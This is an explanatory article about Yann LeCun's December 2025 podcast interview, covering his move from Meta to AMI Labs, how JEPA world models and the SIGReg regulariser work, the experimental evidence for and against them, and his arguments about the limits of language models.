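# Yann LeCun on The Information Bottleneck podcast (December 2025): world models, the limits of language models, and AI safety

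## The interview and LeCun's move from Meta to his own company

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In December 2025, aged 65, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and about to leave after twelve years there. On 15 December, the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* published a long interview with him. He argued that the technology behind ChatGPT will not lead to human-level intelligence, that reaching it requires systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and that engineers can make such systems safe by design. He also explained why he was starting a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to build them.

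LeCun was attacking large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make this penalty slightly smaller, then repeats the process on more text. Developers now also train these models on images and by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

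The text-prediction part needs no human labels, because the correct answers are already in the text. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict one part of its data from another. It also works on video, where the network usually needs an encoder to turn an input such as a video frame into a representation (also called an embedding), a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarises the frame. In a useful representation, two frames of the same rolling ball are close together and a frame of a dog is far away. LeCun championed self-supervised learning for years and still supports it, but he disagrees about what the network should predict. An LLM predicts the tokens themselves, while a world model, in his sense, predicts a representation of what the world will be like after a given action.

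### The conversation

The hosts were two AI researchers, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush. They recorded the interview about three weeks before LeCun left Meta, so he was speaking as an employee on his way out and as a founder on his way in. Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025), in *The Information Bottleneck*, divide the hour and fifty minutes into 24 chapters, which group roughly like this:

| Starts at | Matter | Minutes |
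|---|---|---|
| 0:01 | Why AMI, why now, and whether it will publish | 6 |
| 0:07 | World models, the history of self-supervised learning, LeCun's own designs, learning basic physics | 34 |
| 0:41 | Computer games, chess, and why tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines | 15 |
| 0:55 | Safety, and techniques for constraining what a model generates | 9 |
| 1:04 | Meta's reorganisation, rival start-ups, Silicon Valley, China | 14 |
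| 1:18 | Founding a company at 65, and earlier waves of AI hype | 15 |
| 1:33 | Family, career advice, neuroscience, learning without forgetting | 17 |

Shwartz-Ziv had worked with LeCun for years, and that affects how they divide the time. LeCun spends more than fifteen minutes on the history of self-supervised learning and on Siamese networks (two copies of one encoder that compare two inputs) before they reach the design he now favours. The two share a technical vocabulary, and this part is valuable for anyone who wants to know how the method works and where it came from. They spend much less time on the business, with two minutes on whether AMI will do its research in the open and no chapter on customers, revenue or a release date. They discuss safety for under eight minutes before turning to techniques for constrained generation, and that isn't much time for a claim as large as the one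 LeCun makes about it. An interviewer from one of the laboratories he was criticising would presumably have divided the time differently.

The podcast's own transcript is the fullest record of what LeCun said, but it contains errors. For instance, it gives the wrong full name for LeJEPA, one of his training methods, which the paper calls Latent-Euclidean JEPA. An odd phrase in the transcript may therefore be a transcription error.

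The episode's title, "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is also broader than the quotation printed beneath it. In the quotation, LeCun criticizes one particular approach, which is to take LLMs, add synthetic data, hire thousands of people to correct them, and invent new variations on reinforcement learning. He said of this approach, "It's just never going to work." Someone could agree and still expect LLMs to be one component of an AGI system.

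### Why he left Meta

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. According to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025), he had spent five years as founding director of FAIR, Meta's long-term AI research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist. He left as Meta was turning towards more powerful LLMs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

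LeCun's account in the interview fits that timing. He said that industrial laboratories were publishing less than they used to, and that Meta was pushing FAIR towards shorter-term work that would serve the company's LLMs. LeCun thinks LLMs are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so from his point of view the laboratory he founded was being made to support the wrong project. He had already expressed this opinion publicly, saying at an MIT symposium that he had been "not making friends in various corners of Silicon Valley, including at Meta" by predicting that world models would displace today's LLMs (Tech Brew, 2025).

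But in the post announcing his departure, LeCun described AMI as a continuation of a research programme he had pursued for several years with colleagues at FAIR and New York University (NYU). Smith reported that Meta would not invest in AMI but that the two companies planned a partnership. Meta had housed this research for years, so LeCun's complaint is better read as being about the company's priorities and direction than as a claim that it had shut the work down.

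LeCun said his other reason for leaving was that investors would now fund a start-up that spends its first years on research, a claim that events confirmed sooner than any other he made in the interview. Long-term computing research has mostly been done in universities and the laboratories of very large firms, because few investors would pay for years of work with no product at the end.

### The monoculture argument

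LeCun's broadest complaint was that Silicon Valley as a whole was "LLM-pilled", slang for converted to a belief in LLMs. He attributed this to competition. The leading firms sell similar products and watch each other closely. A firm that moves its best people onto a different method falls behind on the current one during the experiment, and if the experiment fails, that time is wasted. So each firm does what the others do, and this can happen even if many people inside those firms suspect that a better method exists. He made the same point more sharply at a conference that December, where, as Smith reported, he called Silicon Valley "completely hypnotized" by current generative models and said that research on other methods had to move to Paris.

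This description of incentives seems fairly accurate, and it doesn't depend on LeCun being right about LLMs. But firms would converge in the same way if LLMs were simply the best method available, so their convergence isn't evidence that they have all missed something. The argument explains how firms could neglect a better approach, but whether they have is a technical question.

Some facts also don't fit the word "monoculture" well. Tech Brew noted in the same month that Google, Nvidia and Meta had all built world models, though people use the term loosely and those systems may not resemble what LeCun has in mind. The interview has a chapter on the start-ups Safe Superintelligence (advanced AI), Physical Intelligence (robots) and Wayve (self-driving cars). It would be more defensible to say that the big firms put the great majority of their effort into one method and treat the others as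 side bets.

LeCun also had a strong financial incentive to describe the incumbents as a herd. Four days after the episode came out, Smith reported that LeCun was in talks to raise about €500 million. He had held the view for years before he had a company to fund, which counts in his favour, but the interview also served as a pitch for that company.

His remarks on China are part of the same complaint. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. LeCun pointed out that American companies were closing up while the best open models were coming from China, which the hosts call "the open source paradox" in their chapter title. This matters a great deal to researchers outside the big laboratories, because they can take an open model apart. But LeCun also wants variety, and the Chinese models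 do less for that, because they are LLMs too and publishing a good one makes it easier for everybody else to build the same thing.

### What AMI set out to do, and its first year

In the interview, LeCun described AMI as a company with offices in Paris, New York and elsewhere that would publish its research and eventually sell products to industries whose data are continuous and noisy. Text comes in discrete units from a fixed list, which suits a model that assigns a probability to each possible next unit. Readings from a chemical plant or a heart monitor can take any value within a range, arrive from many sensors at once, and contain a good deal of unpredictable variation. AMI's commercial plan rests on LeCun's bet that a model which learns to ignore that variation will handle such data better than a successor to ChatGPT.

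The company's public statements since then match what he said. On its website, AMI Labs lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as targets. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) adds hardware design, giving the example of customers analysing aircraft components for possible improvements. It also cites a job posting about models that predict the future state of their surroundings and use the predictions to plan sequences of actions. Serena, an investor, gives the company's locations as Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore in its profile *AMI Labs*.

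LeCun is executive chairman and does not run the company day to day. He chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. Saining Xie is chief science officer. Nabla is due to get first access to AMI's models, with the aim of building healthcare systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. This gives AMI a concrete early use in a field where reliability is worth paying for. However, the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand, because LeBrun remains chairman and chief AI scientist of Nabla, AMI's first announced partner.

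Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported on 10 March that AMI, not yet three months old, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. If the whole sum bought new shares, the company was then worth about $4.5 billion and the new investors held a little under 23 percent of it. In December AMI had sought about $586 million at roughly the same valuation, so it raised about three quarters more than its target. The backers included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

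The funding round bears out LeCun's claim that investors will now pay for research. It also helps show that the monoculture argument applies less to investors than to firms in a close race. An investor can fund both LLM companies and AMI and needs only one of them to succeed, while a firm in a close race has much less room to hedge. The round is weak evidence that world models will work, because investors who can hedge don't need to think AMI is likely to succeed, only that the payoff would be very large if it did.

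LeCun told Wired in March, as SiliconANGLE relayed, that AMI would release its first models "quickly". In July, he spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris about what AMI was building and why he had left Meta to build it, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that AMI has put a product on sale or released a model under its own name. This is no great failing for a company less than a year old that said it would begin with research, but "quickly" has begun to look optimistic. It is too early to judge his larger prediction, made at the MIT symposium, that world models would become the dominant AI architecture in three to five years, or somewhere between 2028 and 2030.

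### Does AMI publish?

LeCun holds that unpublished work isn't really research. That is too strong as a definition. British government cryptographers worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it secret for more than two decades, and it would be strange to say they weren't doing research. A more plausible claim is that unpublished work is less reliable. Researchers who compare their methods only with their own earlier ones, on tests they chose themselves, can easily overestimate their results, and publication lets people with no stake in those results look for flaws.

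By that standard AMI has made the right promise, since it commits on its website to working with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". There is encouraging evidence that it is keeping the promise, but it is hard to tell how much of the work is AMI's. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) covered a group of preprints from LeCun's circle in late May, some supporting his approach and some showing that current models remain brittle. In July Pascale Fung, one of AMI's founders, argued for world models in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, around the time of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. On 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a frequent co-author, posted a study on model size and data. According to Cadot's summary in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), it found that a small model with well-chosen data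 forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

However, LeCun kept his professorship at NYU, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. A professor would be publishing papers anyway, so his name on a preprint doesn't show that AMI is publishing the work its investors paid for. Better evidence would be papers on the models AMI means to sell, with code and weights that outsiders can run. AMI will also face the same pressure that LeCun blames for making the other laboratories less open. It has large rivals working on world models, and its investors may at some point ask why those rivals should read its results for free.

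## How the world models LeCun proposes work

A driver can tell roughly where the car would go if she turned the wheel, without turning it. LeCun's world models are meant to give a machine the same ability. They represent a scene without most of what the camera recorded, and predict within that representation what an action will lead to.

LeCun wants a model that represents much less detail than a physics engine or a video generator. A computer game's physics engine tracks the position and shape of every object and updates them with equations that programmers wrote. A video generator produces the next frames as images, so it has to determine the colour of every leaf in view.

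In the interview he argued that science already works this way. To predict the air flow around a wing, engineers divide the air into cells and track a few quantities in each one, such as velocity and density, instead of tracking individual molecules. The gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas that may contain 10²³ molecules. An astronomer can predict where Jupiter will be from only six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity.

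These examples show how much a small state can predict, but in each one a person had already picked the question and knew which details mattered to it. Six numbers are enough for Jupiter because the question is about its orbit and we already know Newton's law and the mass of the Sun. They can't predict the Great Red Spot, and a precise forecast of the orbit also has to include the other planets. The gas law applies to a gas that has settled to an even temperature and isn't close to condensing. The wing engineers chose their cells knowing which small swirls they could approximate.

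LeCun's system has to find those details by itself from video, usually before anyone has given it a task. He proposes that training keep whatever helps to predict the next state and drop the rest. That works if the predictable details are also the important ones, which experiments since the interview have found to be true in some cases but not others.

### Predicting representations, and collapse

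LeCun worked for years on networks that predict video pixel by pixel, but he gave up that approach because much of any video is unpredictable. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. If the network is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the average of the two futures, an image with a faint ball on each side, which never happens. A video generator can avoid this blur by sampling one possible future, but it still uses much of its capacity on details such as leaves and carpet.

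LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the current frame and the next one into representations, and a second network predicts the second representation from the first. If nobody can predict how leaves will flutter, the encoder can reduce the prediction error by omitting them.

JEPA can reduce its prediction error by leaving unpredictable detail out of its representations, but it can reduce the error further by leaving everything out. Suppose the encoder returns (0, 0) for every image, whether it shows a ball on the left, a ball on the right or a dog, and the predictor always returns (0, 0) too. The prediction error is zero on every video, but the representation is useless. This failure is called collapse. Pixel prediction is much less prone to it, because a network can't reproduce an image from a representation that contains nothing. JEPA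 doesn't predict pixels, so it lacks this safeguard, and much of the history LeCun told in the interview is about finding other ways to prevent collapse.

LeCun began with Siamese networks, which he and colleagues at Bell Labs used in 1993 to check signatures. They trained twin encoders on pairs of signatures, pulling the representations together if both signatures were genuine and pushing them apart if one was a forgery. An encoder that gives every input the same representation fails on the pairs that include a forgery. The weakness of this method, called contrastive learning, is that it only separates the pairs someone supplies. An encoder can waste space in a representation with hundreds of dimensions in a great many ways, and ruling them out takes a great many pairs.

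Barlow Twins, from 2021, does not use mismatched pairs. It requires each number in the representation to vary across inputs, and different numbers to be uncorrelated, so that each adds new information. VICReg, which followed soon after, puts similar requirements into separate penalties for variance and covariance. Both methods rule out the constant encoder, but an encoder can meet their requirements and still be poor. For example, an encoder could send every image to one of four points, (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) or (0, −√2), equally often. Each coordinate would have a variance of one and the two would be uncorrelated, as required, but the encoder could only tell four kinds of image apart.

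SIGReg closes this gap by constraining the whole distribution. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use it to push the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction. They chose that target because nobody knows in advance which tasks a general-purpose representation will be used for. They proved that for any uneven spread, there is some task on which a simple predictor built on the representation does worse than it would with an even spread.

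### The equations

LeJEPA learns from still images and has no actions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, extended it to video with actions, and their system is the clearest small example of what LeCun has in mind. Let $o_t$ be the camera frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action. Then

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the representation and the hat marks a prediction. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and $z_t$ contains 192. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

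$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is a batch of representations and λ, usually 0.1, sets how much the second term counts. The first term rewards a predictable representation and the second makes collapse expensive.

Testing whether points in 192 dimensions follow a bell curve is hard, but testing a list of single numbers is easy. SIGReg therefore draws 1,024 random directions. For each direction $u$ it computes the projection $h_n = z_n \cdot u$ of every representation in the batch, a sort of shadow on a line, and compares the list of shadows with the standard bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the shadows match in every direction then the whole cloud of points does too. The comparison for one direction is

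$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt$$

The average inside the bars is a kind of fingerprint of the list, the term after it is the fingerprint of the bell curve, and $w$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. SIGReg is the mean of $T$ over all directions. For the collapsed encoder, every $h_n$ is zero, so the average equals 1 for every $t$. At $t = 2$, the bell curve's fingerprint is about 0.14, so the squared gap is about 0.75, compared with near zero for a healthy batch.

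### Planning

The trained model has no goal of its own. A user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead there:

1. Encode the present frame and the goal picture.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of actions and run the predictor through each for five steps, feeding every prediction back in as the next state.
3. Score each sequence by $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal's.
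4. Keep the 30 best, draw 300 new sequences resembling them, and repeat for up to 30 rounds.
5. Carry out the first few actions of the result, look at the world again, and plan afresh.

The last step matters because prediction errors build up along a sequence, though in their own tests Maes and colleagues carried out the whole five-step plan before observing again. One plan can take 45,000 predictor steps, which would be very slow if each step produced a full image. The same model can also be used to plan for any goal that somebody can photograph, without retraining or a reward signal. LeCun's safety proposal adds guardrails to this search, which are further conditions that a plan must meet.

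### How well it has worked

The evidence for the representations is fairly good. Researchers commonly test an encoder with a linear probe, which means they freeze the encoder and train only a simple linear classifier on its output. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA reached 79% this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) lists slightly higher scores for two other methods: 79.3% for an earlier JEPA, and 79.8% for iBOT, a different self-supervised method that used a smaller network. LeJEPA's advance is that it avoids collapse without the collection of tricks that earlier methods needed. The same comparison gives some support to LeCun's case against predicting pixels, since a network trained to reconstruct images scored 75.1% after 1,600 passes through the data, and a LeJEPA network of similar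 size scored 75.6% after 100.

Planning requires much more than good representations of photographs. The most striking demonstration predates the interview and used real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that also takes the robot's actions as input. They ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%, over ten attempts per object in each laboratory. However, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so the system didn't have to work out the order of events.

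LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Its four tasks are all simulated: pushing a T-shaped block into place, moving a cube with a robot arm, bending a two-jointed arm into position, and steering a dot through a door between two rooms. On the block task, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, whose encoder was trained on about 124 million images, and 78% for PLDM, the closest earlier method. LeWorldModel also planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

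I would put more weight on the speed than on the success rates.

The test had 50 cases, so LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM amounts to two cases. Its lead over PLDM depends on the search procedure. When Maes and colleagues replaced the sampling search with a standard gradient method, LeWorldModel fell to 84% and PLDM rose slightly to 80%. On the other tasks, LeWorldModel did best on the two-jointed arm, came slightly behind DINO-WM on the cube, and scored below both DINO-WM and PLDM on the two rooms, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with so few moving parts is hard to spread over a 192-dimensional bell curve.

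Two of their side experiments bear on LeCun's argument. Adding a pixel-reconstruction penalty during training cut success on the block task from 96% to 86%, as he would predict, though this is one task and the results varied considerably between training runs. They also tested the model on impossible events. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. The model's representation recorded the cube's position almost perfectly but its orientation hardly at all. That did little harm here, but a robot fitting a key into a lock would need to know the key's orientation.

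All four tasks are also short. The goals lay 25 time steps away and the system had 50 steps to reach them, enough for two plans. In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a stack of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below it and in its own representation. The top level makes a rough plan to reach the goal, the first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below, and the bottom level chooses the movements. With three levels, success at steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze rose from 18% to 73%, with less computation. All five authors list AMI as an affiliation, and they released their code.

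This is probably the best evidence so far that leaving out information helps. The higher levels dropped information about the robot's legs and kept its location, so distance in their representation was a better measure of progress through the maze. An alternative stack that used one shared representation at every level did about half as well.

The same paper contains the best evidence against relying on predictability alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next. Within an episode, the room is the easiest thing to predict because it doesn't change. The encoder represented the room but not the robot, and planning performance was zero. They fixed this by adding a third penalty, based on how well a small network can infer the action taken between two successive representations.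 The encoder then has to keep information about whatever the action changed. This is a sensible fix, but it means the designers decided what matters, much as the astronomer did for Jupiter. Zhang and colleagues scored the resulting plans against recorded human demonstrations, and no robot carried them out.

### Objections to SIGReg

Das and Chaudhari argue that SIGReg doesn't achieve its aim and that the aim itself is wrong. To support the first claim, they searched for batches of representations that used only 32 of 64 available dimensions but looked as Gaussian as possible, and 90% of them passed the test inside SIGReg. Using more random directions didn't help, but using larger batches did. Training won't necessarily produce batches like these, which were built to fool the test, but they also found that ordinary LeJEPA training used far fewer dimensions than were available.

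Their second point is that the two halves of the LeJEPA penalty conflict. In a round Gaussian, the length of a representation is independent of its direction. But when different crops of an ambiguous photograph get different representations, training can reduce the disagreement by shortening them, which ties length to direction. Das and Chaudhari dropped the independence requirement. Their replacement matched the final ImageNet accuracy of a close variant of LeJEPA in about a fifth of the training and ended 1.8 points higher. This is a serious criticism of SIGReg but a much weaker one of JEPA, since their method still predicts representations. They also tested it on images, not on planning.

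Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA's representation can match the real state of the world. LeJEPA recovers the true underlying variables, up to a rotation, if those variables are Gaussian, independent of each other and statistically stable over time, and if each changes by a fixed rule plus random noise. Within the broader class of worlds they studied, only the Gaussian distribution guarantees this.

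Jupiter's coordinates don't meet these demanding conditions. They trace something close to a circle, so they are neither Gaussian nor independent. Klindt and colleagues saw the effect of breaking the conditions on a simulated two-jointed arm. A linear readout recovered 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the angles were drawn at random from a Gaussian, but never more than 50% overall when they were recorded during the arm's ordinary movements. LeWorldModel still planned well on the same kind of arm, so a model can apparently be useful for simple tasks without recovering the true state. Klindt and colleagues' theorem covers only the encoder, and leaves open whether the predictor learns what actions do.

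### Generative rivals

LeCun conceded in the interview that his contrast between predicting pixels and predicting representations is less sharp than it first sounds. Many video generators compress each frame into a representation, predict there, and then turn the result back into an image. The two approaches still differ in how the encoder learns. A generator's encoder usually learns to reconstruct the image, so it has to keep details such as leaves, while a JEPA encoder learns alongside the predictor and can drop them. This difference is presumably why he called the self-driving company Wayve half right, since it builds world models, but generative ones.

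Generative world models are far more common. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, classified 163 systems and found 100 that generate by diffusion or token by token, against five JEPAs, although their selection rules left out pure representation learning. They judged that generative models can already replace traditional simulators in some interactive settings, but that objects still appear and vanish without cause and scenes drift over long runs. Only six of the 163 systems let a program query an object's state while the model is running. LeCun can fairly cite the drift as evidence for his approach, but it is no easier for a program to get an object's state from 192 unlabelled numbers.

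Reconstruction has also worked well for control. Wang and colleagues note that DreamerV3, which learns a compact state partly by reconstructing its observations, trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. An earlier version of Dreamer learned on a real robot. Unlike JEPA planners, these systems need a reward signal and learn one task at a time, but their results make it hard to argue that reconstruction is a dead end. It is more defensible to say that reconstruction wastes capacity, though how much that matters at large scale is still unclear.

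### Who had the idea first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist with a long record of priority disputes, appeared on the same podcast in 2026 and claimed that JEPA repeats work he did in 1992. In that work, two networks receive different but related inputs and learn outputs that predict each other, while an additional term keeps the outputs informative. This is the core of JEPA, including the guard against collapse. But Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton also published a closely related method in 1992, and LeCun's Siamese networks followed in 1993, so several researchers seem to have been developing similar ideas at about the same time.

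LeCun thinks having an idea is only the first of many steps. That reasonably describes where most of the work lies, but it doesn't settle whom to cite. *LeWorldModel* credits Schmidhuber's 2018 paper with David Ha on world models but doesn't mention the 1992 work, which it could easily have acknowledged in a sentence. Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early version of the principle, but a much weaker one to the methods that made it trainable on raw video, which took roughly another thirty years to develop.

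## LeCun's case against language models and against general intelligence

In the interview, LeCun concluded that LLMs will never reach superintelligence through further training with more synthetic data (text generated by other models), human tutoring and reinforcement learning. He granted that LLMs are useful, but in a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional".

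His argument about data is the best known and probably the weakest. His argument about robots has held up best.

### The four-year-old

The data argument is a short sum. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each:

$$30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

A person reading nonstop would need more than 100,000 years to get through 10¹⁴ bytes of text. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, or roughly one byte per second for each fibre in the two optic nerves. At that rate, 10¹⁴ bytes take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 14,000 hours (he says 15,000). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has already taken in as many bytes as the LLM.

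LeCun still uses this argument. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) described a clip, circulating in late November, in which he starts from 20 trillion tokens and arrives at the same total. Twenty trillion tokens would come to 60% of that total, but the difference hardly matters because the argument is about orders of magnitude.

One objection is that bytes don't measure useful information. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes. LeCun replies that self-supervised networks learn from redundancy. They can't learn anything from a string of random digits, which has no redundancy, but they can learn something about how balls move by learning to predict a video of one rolling, because the video is partly predictable.

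This is correct, but it means the byte count no longer works as a measure, since the most redundant video is one of a blank wall. The DROID experiment ran into this problem when the encoder learned to represent the unchanging room but not the robot.

LeCun's own work also shows that the amount of video isn't the main obstacle. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, as much as 60 four-year-olds have seen together, yet it still had help with the intermediate stages of moving a cup. LeCun would probably agree that the method matters more than the amount. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he recalled believing that a system that could learn from video could do everything, and said video had turned out to be much harder to learn from than text.

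People born blind are another difficulty for this argument, because they miss nearly all of the data it counts and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

So the sum shows that text is a small part of what a child takes in, but not that the rest is necessary. In the November clip, LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. That may well be true, but the leading developers' models now also learn from images, and reinforcement learning adds experience that the sum leaves out. A model that attempts a million proofs and learns from the ones that pass a checker isn't limited to what people have already written.

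### The pushed table

Second, LeCun argues that LLMs repeat facts about the world without understanding them. An LLM will correctly answer that pushing a table also moves an object on it, but LeCun calls this regurgitation, the result of fine-tuning on such questions.

No answer from the LLM could count against this argument, because LeCun can take a wrong answer as evidence that the model doesn't understand tables and a right one as evidence that somebody trained it on that answer. A fair test needs situations that the training data can't have covered, or a measure that doesn't depend on words.

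Meta's researchers tried the second approach with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They showed it pairs of short videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and checked whether its prediction error was higher on the impossible one. The Decoder reported that V-JEPA showed a much stronger grasp of physics than multimodal LLMs such as Gemini and Qwen, with far less training data. This is real evidence for LeCun, since nobody had taught V-JEPA which videos were impossible. But the LLMs had to answer questions about the videos, while V-JEPA only needed a higher prediction error on the impossible ones. Those LLMs are also now several generations old.

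LeCun's wording has since become more careful. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that LLMs do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He made a larger concession the same day, saying that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

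If LLMs can go beyond existing knowledge in mathematics, then predicting tokens doesn't inevitably lead to regurgitation, and LeCun needs another reason why they should fail elsewhere. The reason he gave in Seoul, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), is that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most real-world information is far harder to predict.

That is reasonable for raw video, but it doesn't explain the mathematics. The steps of a proof that mathematicians failed to find for decades aren't predictable in any ordinary sense. A better explanation is probably that a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable score that takes little compute to produce. If so, LLMs could also improve at physical tasks wherever a simulator is accurate enough to score their attempts.

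### A small text JEPA against large LLMs

LeCun's most technical criticism of next-token prediction came on 29 October in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. The standard test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, researchers list the ten nearest images according to an image encoder and the ten nearest captions according to a text model, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%.

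The best LLM they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 15.4%. Their own text JEPA scored 18.4% with 109 million parameters, about 660 times fewer, and with less than a hundredth of the training text.

Balestriero and LeCun attribute the difference to what each network learns to match. The JEPA sees two descriptions of the same picture and learns to give them similar representations, so training rewards it for keeping the scene and dropping the wording. An LLM learns to match the beginning of a document with its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. To check this, they used photographs with five captions each. In the main dimensions of the representation, the scene accounted for 80% for the JEPA and 61% for a next-token model trained on the same captions. In a larger comparison on web text, a next-token model needed 900 million samples to reach the overlap that a JEPA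 of the same size reached with 21.6 million.

The comparison between training methods is fairly convincing, because both networks were trained on texts from the same collection. The comparison with the large LLMs is weaker. An image captioning model generated two thirds of the JEPA's training texts, so the captions gave it some knowledge of images. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases made from text alone cut the score from 10.7% to 6.0%. One of the four full-size JEPA runs, with a different SIGReg weight, reached only 12.1%, which is below Qwen's score. Balestriero and LeCun also tuned the training settings only for their own method.

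More importantly, the score measures agreement with an image encoder, not reasoning. The text JEPA can't write a sentence or a proof. Cadot's summary therefore goes too far in saying that it forms a better picture of the world than the LLM does.

The paper's findings are also in tension with the data argument. None of the text models had been trained on images, yet Qwen's overlap with the image encoder was about fifteen times the level expected by chance. Text evidently contains quite a lot of information about what the world looks like.

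### Cats, games and cars

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many tasks people find easy are hard to automate, while many they find hard are easy to automate. LeCun said that computers have done calculus for decades, but no robot can do what a cat can. He thinks people are bad at chess because it requires exploring a huge tree of moves and countermoves, and they can hold very little of it in memory.

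NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that also came up in the interview, is harder for machines than chess. The map is different in every game, death is permanent, and a player has to learn how hundreds of objects interact. FAIR researchers turned it into a test for AI in 2020. In a public contest the following year, hand-written programs beat neural networks, and no entry came close to winning the game.

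ARC-AGI-3, a set of short games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, better shows what current LLMs can do in an unfamiliar game. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

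That result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that LLMs can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions, which he was still defending in May on Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He could fairly reply that these environments have few possible actions and no noise. NetHack is also much longer and less forgiving, so a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 might still die early in NetHack. But the claim that LLMs can't plan in a messy physical world is narrower than the claim that they can't plan.

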